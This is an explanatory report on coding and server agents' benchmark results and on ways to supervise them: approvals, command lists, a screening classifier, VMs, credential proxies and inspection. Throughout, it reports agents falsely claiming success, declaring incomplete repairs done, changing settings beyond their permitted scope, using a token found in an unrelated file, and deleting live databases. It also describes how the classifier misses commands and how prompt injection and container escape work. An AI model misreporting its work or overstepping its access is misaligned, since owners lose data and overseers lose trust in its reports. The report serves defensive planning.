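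SetupBench, from July 2025, was an early test of set-up work. Agents started in a bare Linux sandbox and had to prepare a working environment, and a fixed command checked whether they had succeeded. Later benchmarks cover more of what happens on a server.

Terminal-Bench is the broadest of these benchmarks. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks in areas such as system administration, security and machine learning, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026). Each task comes with an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution.

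The *DeployBench* tasks are narrower, but less is set up for the agent in advance. The agent gets a research paper, its code and a new cloud VM without graphics drivers, and it may not use Docker. Of the 51 tasks, 22 need a graphics processor and 5 require the agent to build a custom Linux kernel and boot it in a VM.

Tang and colleagues' DevOps-Gym contains over 700 tasks on software written in Java and Go. Most involve fixing bugs or writing tests, but 54 involve building and configuring projects and about 30 involve monitoring.

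Two more benchmarks cover site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running. In *ITBench* (Jha, 2025), agents resolved only 11.4% of such scenarios. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) reports 13.8% for a version with 94 scenarios instead of 102. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* adapts ITBench to test diagnosis from saved records. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) instead tests live repairs in 20 tasks, each with one or more faults in a realistic business or chat application.

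| Benchmark | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Every test passes | 83.4% (GPT-5.5) |
| *DeployBench* | A small version of the paper's experiment runs and gives the expected output | 51.0% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| DevOps-Gym, building | The project builds and any new feature works | 51.9% (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| DevOps-Gym, monitoring | The agent names the right type of fault | 20.6% (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
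| ITBench-AA | The agent names the components responsible, with credit depending on how many wrong ones it adds | 56.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Incident-Arena | The service recovers, and the repair lasts and stays within its permitted scope | 64.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |

These scores can't be ranked against each other because the tasks, scaffolds and models all differ. The DevOps-Gym results come from 2025 models and probably understate what current agents can do.

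Terminal-Bench has also changed a lot between versions, and flaws in the benchmark caused some earlier failures. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes changes to 28 tasks. On eight, the limits on time, memory or processing power were so tight that even the reference solution didn't always finish. On another, the tests required a different database language from the one in the instruction.

Later versions of Terminal-Bench have harder tasks. Since version 3.0, agents have been able to use the open internet, as Karpathy's agent did, and the instruction has included the time limit. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, and Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first. To keep the benchmark useful, Terminal-Bench removes a task once all the latest models solve it five times out of five. Because this removes the most routine tasks, the average score can't show how reliable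 agents have become on routine work.

Owners who leave an agent unattended may also care how much of a failed job it finished. On version 2.0, Sander and colleagues' single GPT-5-mini agent solved 30% of the tasks and passed 51% of the individual tests, which means it passed about 31% of the tests on average in its failed attempts. A partly configured server can be more trouble than an empty one if the owner has to work out which parts are correct.

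### Reporting success after the wrong test

Stopping too soon is the main problem on *DeployBench*. In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent stopped on its own before it reached a limit. In its written reports, it claimed success in 60 of those runs and partial success in another 32.

Most of these agents had tested something. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, had to install AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. It wrote a small test with a toy model and reported success when the test passed. But the test covered too little, and the actual experiment failed at once because it needed a software library that the agent had never installed.

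A generic check for missing packages, compilation errors and crashes would have missed 99 of the 181 failed runs. Only a test written for the particular experiment revealed those failures. An owner can include a similar test in the instruction by naming one real task that the finished server must perform.

Harder tasks did not always have lower success rates. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 67% of the easy tasks, 45% of the medium ones and 47% of the hard ones. The five kernel tasks were especially difficult, with an average success rate of 24% across the five models. Old software was also hard to install. For a storage program from 2011, GPT-5.3-Codex had to write a 52-line compatibility file and change eight other files. GPT-5.4-Mini couldn't get that far and reported that it had only partly succeeded.

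### Watching a system for faults

In DevOps-Gym's monitoring tasks, the agent itself watches a running application with standard Linux tools and has to name the problem, such as a memory leak, or recognise that nothing is wrong. In FDE-Bench's monitoring tasks, the agent instead sets up a monitoring program.

Claude Code with Claude 4 Sonnet got about one in five monitoring tasks right. Tang and colleagues attribute 37% of the monitoring errors to agents that ran a command once instead of watching over time, and another 26% to agents that answered without monitoring or before finishing the diagnosis. A memory leak is hard to see in one reading because it shows up as a change between readings. A script that records memory use every minute would give the agent those readings without requiring it to keep checking.

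DevOps-Gym also has fewer than 20 tasks that chain four stages: repairing a build, finding a fault in the running program, fixing the code and writing a test. No agent completed a whole chain. This is weak evidence for Tang and colleagues' conclusion that agents can't carry information from one stage to the next, because even an agent that did so perfectly would probably have scored zero on so few tasks. Multiplying the best agent's separate success rates for the four kinds of work gives 0.35%, or about one success in 280 chains.

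### Repairing a live service

In the original ITBench, an agent succeeded if the alert cleared, according to Fu and colleagues. On Incident-Arena, the service also has to meet limits on speed and errors for three minutes under continued traffic. The grader then restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent made only permitted changes and left protected data intact. An agent might clear an alert by emptying a queue of customers' messages, but it would fail Incident-Arena's checks.

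Ten models made 3,000 attempts in all, each with an hour to work. The agents typically made their first correct change after 3.3 minutes. They made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but only 59% of those attempts passed.

About half of the other 41% failed because the service had not recovered properly. Sometimes a queue was still emptying when the agent declared the job done. More often, the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that the agent did not repair. Most of the rest failed a safety check, in some cases because the agent changed a correct setting again.

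Partial repairs were even less likely to work. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the reference fix in 595 attempts. They declared 549 of these complete, but only 15 passed.

More reasoning effort did little to improve success. For the eight models with five effort levels, the success rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the average cost of an attempt rose by a factor of 2.3. When agents kept making changes after the full fix, 53% of attempts passed, compared with 70% when they left the system alone. Part of this gap may arise because agents keep changing things when a repair isn't working. Still, after making a repair, an agent would often do better to wait and test the service under normal load than to keep adjusting it.

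Artificial Analysis' diagnosis scores don't show how often agents can fix the problems they diagnose. Fu and colleagues cite a study called R2Act, in which agents chose an invalid recovery action for 40% to 62% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly.

Agents in Incident-Arena have narrow permissions, so they resemble a company's on-call engineer more than Claude Code with an administrator's password. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a home migration because its agents have root access over SSH and its tasks include deploying, recovering and moving systems. However, it has only 12 tasks so far.

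### The success rate a job needs

An agent that succeeds half the time can be very useful on a disposable VM, because the owner can test the result, delete the machine if the test fails and start again. If attempts were independent, this would take two attempts on average, at a few dollars each. But an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, so it makes sense to change the model or the instruction after two or three similar failures.

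For other jobs, the required success rate depends on what a failure costs. If a success saves the owner S and a failure costs C, the owner breaks even when the agent's success rate is C / (S + C). The table uses invented failure costs and assumes each success saves $300 of the owner's time.

| Job | Cost of failure | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a new server on a disposable VM | $5 in fees and rent | 2% |
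| Change a live shop that has a tested backup | $3,000 in lost sales | 91% |
| Move the only copy of a company's records | $100,000 | 99.7% |

The first row applies only if the owner can recognise a failure. If the agent falsely reports success and the owner starts storing photos on the server, the failure costs more than $5. Repeated jobs also need a higher success rate than single ones. An agent that installs updates every week and succeeds 99% of the time has a 59% chance of getting through a year without a failure.

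No benchmark result comes close to supporting the last row. Even if an agent's true success rate were high enough, it would take about 1,000 consecutive successes on comparable jobs to show with 95% confidence that the rate was at least 99.7%. Some failures also affect more than the assigned job. In 448 of the Incident-Arena attempts (15%), the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change, and most of these changes were in a different part of the system from the fault.

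On DBA-Bench, cited by Fu and colleagues, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. Even the human rate would be too low for the last row of the table.

If the owner copies the records to a machine the agent can't reach and tests a restore before the migration begins, a failed migration leads only to some downtime and another attempt. The owner can then use an agent that is much less than 99.7% reliable.

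## Kinds of supervision and what each would have changed

An owner can guard against an agent's mistakes by stopping bad commands before they run or by limiting the damage they can do. The simplest safeguard is a written rule, which works only while the model retains and follows it. PocketOS's agent had a rule against destructive git commands but didn't apply it to disk volumes, and Summer Yue's agent no longer had her instruction when it deleted her inbox.

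Some safeguards hold whatever the model does. An operating system blocks writes to a read-only folder, and a hosting company rejects a delete request if the token lacks permission. Permission prompts, command lists and screening by a second model are weaker than these safeguards but stronger than a written rule. The agent can't normally switch them off, but they stop a bad command only if a person or program recognises it as bad.

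### Approving each command

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in the company's earlier post.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The classifier, the second model that screens commands in Claude Code's auto mode, judged the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

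| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. Using both would have caught 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

They also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Setting up a server can easily take more than 50 commands, and some of the riskiest, such as closing the old login route, come near the end.

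The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad approval did them no harm. People whose own files were at risk might read more carefully before approving a command. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product that did better. But the gap is so large that the classifier would probably still do better after a generous correction for both problems, at least on obviously dangerous commands.

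### Lists of allowed and forbidden commands

An allow list names commands that can run without a prompt, and a deny list names commands that must not run. In Claude Code, deny rules apply even when the user has switched off permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The `dontAsk` mode runs only the tools the owner has approved in advance.

Both kinds of list depend on the text of a command. pserey noticed that a rule allowing `ssh` allows anything the agent sends through it, and rules allowing programming languages have the same problem. A rule allowing `python` would have allowed the script that deleted 48,218 files from a Windows computer. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of those rules allowed every command or every Python or Node program. Auto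 mode ignores such broad rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

A deny list fails when the owner doesn't think of every dangerous form of a command. A rule against `terraform destroy` may not match `terraform apply -destroy`, which does the same thing.

An exact allow list suits a job that repeats, such as a nightly check with three known commands. It is much less practical for a first installation, because the owner doesn't know which commands are needed until the agent has found out.

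### A second model that screens commands

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the commands' output. Leaving out the explanations keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to approve something, and leaving out the output protects the classifier from hostile text on a web page. Without the output, though, the classifier may see a command to delete a volume but not the listing of its contents.

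The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it would block the command, it checks it again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of them, and the full process blocked 0.4%.

The second look also lets through more of the dangerous commands. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

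The classifier missed only 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, probably because the danger was obvious. An overeager agent's command usually looks like a reasonable next step.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people may choose manual approval for riskier work and because a model graded the harm.

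Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval but notes that it still misses 11%. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Trajectory Labs tested 72 such attacks ten times each for Anthropic, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because the models resisted all but 0.09% of attempts when Claude Code ran without it. In Codex's similar Auto-review mode, which OpenAI has since updated, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

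When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person to take over, or ends the run if it is scripted and there is nobody to ask. Scripted runs start in auto mode only if the owner selects it. Anthropic lists Manual as the starting mode for these runs and for Enterprise plans, which contradicts Morph's claim that auto mode became the default on every plan.

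### Why a VM is a stronger barrier than a container

Unlike the classifier, a sandbox doesn't have to judge whether a command is dangerous. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not file-editing tools or connections to other services, so Anthropic considers it insufficient on its own for unattended runs. It also doesn't run on native Windows, so the developer who lost the 48,218 files would have needed a different barrier.

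Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes two defaults that an owner may want to change. Commands can write only in the project folder but can read most of the computer, including any stored tokens. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands anyway, and there may be nobody to see the warning during an overnight run.

A container or VM can enclose the whole agent. Programs in a container ask the host's own kernel to open files, start other programs or send data over the network. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* puts that kernel at 40 million lines of code, and a bug in any part that the container can reach might let a program take control of the host. Its example is a fault in how the kernel reads network packets, which would affect every container on the machine.

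A VM has its own kernel, so a program that exploits a bug in that kernel takes over only the VM. To reach the host, it would also have to break through the hypervisor, the software that provides the VM's simulated disk and network card. A hypervisor usually exposes much less to attack than the host kernel that containers share. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* cautions that VMs aren't automatically safer, because their security depends on the hypervisor. Speed is no longer a strong reason to choose containers, since Firecracker, a program for running small VMs, can start one in under 125 milliseconds.

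On a home server, the folders a container can write to are a more immediate concern than kernel bugs, because an agent can delete everything in them without escaping the container. None of the people who lost data to an agent blamed a kernel bug.

Agents that set up containers need particular care because they have to send commands to Docker's daemon, the background program that creates containers, and access to the host's daemon amounts to control of the host. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* describes a product that gives each agent a small VM with its own daemon. Docker is promoting its own software, but the design does solve this problem.

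A container or VM doesn't protect an outside account if the account's access token is stored inside it. Suppose PocketOS's agent had worked in a VM with the same project folder. Its request would still have reached Railway over the VM's internet connection, and Railway would have accepted the token and deleted the volume. The owner could have limited which websites the VM could reach, but that wouldn't have helped if the agent needed Railway for its job.

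### Credentials outside the agent's reach

The owner can keep the key outside the VM and still let the agent use the service. Anthropic recommends doing this with a proxy, a program outside the VM that adds the key to the agent's requests and forwards them to the service. The agent never sees the key, so it can't save it in a file or use it for another service.

If the proxy adds a powerful key to every request, the agent can still delete a database through it, so the proxy should also check what each request does. It could accept changes to web domains and refuse to delete volumes, even though Railway offered no token with that limit. Someone would have to write and test those rules, which is a lot of work for one small server but reasonable for a company.

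Short-lived credentials keep an agent from using old tokens it happens to find. PocketOS's agent found an old token in a file unrelated to its task, and it could not have used that token if it had expired. Short expiry doesn't protect against an agent that is given a valid token, because even a one-hour token lasts far longer than a deletion that takes nine seconds.

A monitor that runs for months needs a program to renew its credentials. That program has to hold a longer-lasting key, so it should also run where the agent can't read its files.

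### Reviewing the plan

Claude Code's plan mode blocks edits until the user approves a plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People probably read plans more closely, but many may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they spotted a danger.

Reviewing a plan is a good way to settle questions that can't be answered from any single command, such as whether the old server will stay intact until the new one works. Zhou reviewed his migration this way. But a plan to "delete the old test environment" would have looked correct to the developer whose test environment contained links to live files.

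The reviewer can also make a plan worse, as Grigorev did when he overruled Claude's advice to keep his two websites separate.

Agents often have to deal with errors that no plan covered. A plan for PocketOS's routine job would probably not have included deleting a volume.

### Inspecting the result

Inspection is the main defence against an agent reporting unfinished work as complete. It exposed Willison's blank file and Akita's missing dashboards in time to fix them, but it can't bring back data that the agent has permanently deleted.

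On Linux, an overlay filesystem lets the owner inspect changes before they become permanent. The agent sees an ordinary folder and can edit or delete anything in it, but the changes go into a separate layer. The owner can then apply or discard them, as Anthropic explains. If the agent mistakenly deleted thousands of files, the owner would see the deletions listed and could reject them before any files were lost. The overlay has to cover every folder the agent can reach, and it can't protect a database on another company's server.

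Anthropic also recommends checking, after an unattended run, any folders that were left writable. If those include Claude Code's settings, the agent may have added permission rules or commands that start automatically, and those commands could run outside the sandbox the next time someone opens Claude Code.

### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses interactive Claude Code sessions and nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies built on its models. Newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, while people who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

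Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the increase as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, though experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks that need more correction.

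Watching an agent works as supervision only while someone is present. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, fewer than one turn in a thousand would have lasted the 30 minutes that Karpathy's agent worked alone, although the longest turns were considerably longer by January. These interruption rates therefore come mostly from people at their keyboards and are weak evidence about overnight runs.

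Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical information or a correction, as Willison did when he asked about other versions of PyTorch. Claude also stopped on its own, most often to offer the user a choice of approaches (35% of its stops) and sometimes to ask for missing credentials or access (12%). An owner can prevent some of these stops by choosing an approach and testing the logins before leaving.

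OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, among its researchers' successful tasks that would take a person an estimated 4–8 hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI had an agent classify the sessions, which ran from January to July, and excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

The tasks were AI research, not server administration, and an intervention could be a single hint or repeated corrections. OpenAI doesn't say how many would have failed without intervention, and the amount of human work behind the successes is unknown, as it is in FDE-Bench's one-engineer comparison. But an owner who leaves a job of that size running overnight shouldn't rely on a success rate measured with a person on hand. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described pausing access to an internal long-running model after new kinds of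 failure, then restoring limited access with monitoring of whole runs.

### The earlier cases compared

The entries in this table are judgements, since nobody has rerun these cases with different safeguards. A dash means the safeguard would probably have made no difference.

In the approval column, we generously assume that the owner reads every command but knows only what the real owner knew. The VM has internet access, copies of the project's files and the keys the original agent had. Narrow credentials limit the agent's access, including its access to files, to what its assigned job requires.

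| Case and outcome | Approving each command | Command lists | Second model | Disposable VM | Narrow credentials | Plan review | Inspection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willison: blank result file | – | – | – | – | – | – | Shortened |
| mgranda: agent banned from its own server | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Akita: dashboards missing after a move | – | – | – | – | – | – | Shortened |
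| pserey: unrequested git commit | Prevented | Prevented | – | – | – | – | Shortened |
| PocketOS: production database deleted | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | – | Prevented | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5: live database emptied | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Windows junctions: 48,218 live files deleted | – | – | – | Prevented | Prevented | – | – |
| Grigorev: course platform deleted | – | Prevented | – | – | Prevented | – | – |

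The second model would probably have prevented the deletion in the PocketOS case. The classifier doesn't see command output, so it might have had no evidence that the volume held production data, but it had other grounds to block the deletion. Nobody had asked for one, and the agent was using a token from a file unrelated to its job. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised, and its examples of actions to block include an agent that looks for other tokens after a login error. The classifier does miss cases like this, so prevention isn't certain.

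The same classifier is marked with a dash for Grigorev because, although it might well have blocked `terraform destroy`, the agent would then have asked him, and he had already agreed that the command made sense.

The least obvious dash is for narrow credentials in the Opus 5 case. The agent had to repair the database's structure, which generally requires permission to remove tables, and Prisma needed no other permission to empty the database. Only working on a copy would have helped. mgranda's row is empty for a similar reason, since the protection that helped there was a second way to log in. Both protections relied on having a spare, and would have worked however the owner supervised the agent.

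Plan review prevented none of the cases in the table, but this is partly because when a reviewer removes a bad step from a plan, nothing goes wrong and the case is rarely published.

### Karpathy's bottleneck and pserey's keyboard

Karpathy wants agents to keep working without waiting for a person to answer, whereas pserey now runs every command himself.

Karpathy is right that people can't keep up with agents. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Even reading 300 commands from a single home migration would take 100 minutes at 20 seconds each, and the paid testers had stopped noticing most dangers long before their 300th prompt. Nobody has tested whether pasting commands by hand keeps people more alert than clicking "approve".

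pserey has a good case too, because he was working with a disk that might have been failing and data he wanted to keep. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, in the same article that promotes auto mode.

Karpathy's approach suits jobs where the owner can rebuild the machine, the result has a clear test, and the agent has no keys to anything valuable. Willison's container and mgranda's new server come close to meeting these conditions. pserey's approach suits jobs that touch the only copy of some data, or that change remote access when there is no other way in.

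Many jobs include both reversible and irreversible steps. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API were irreversible, which would be two or three in a job of 300 actions. A server migration probably has more, but still few enough for a person to read each one carefully. The agent could do the reversible steps alone on copies and stop before each irreversible one so that a person can read it.

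It is safer to give the agent keys only to copies of the live system, so that any step that changes the live system itself has to wait for the owner. If the owner instead chose which steps need approval by how dangerous the commands look, `prisma migrate diff`, which emptied a live database, would have seemed safe.
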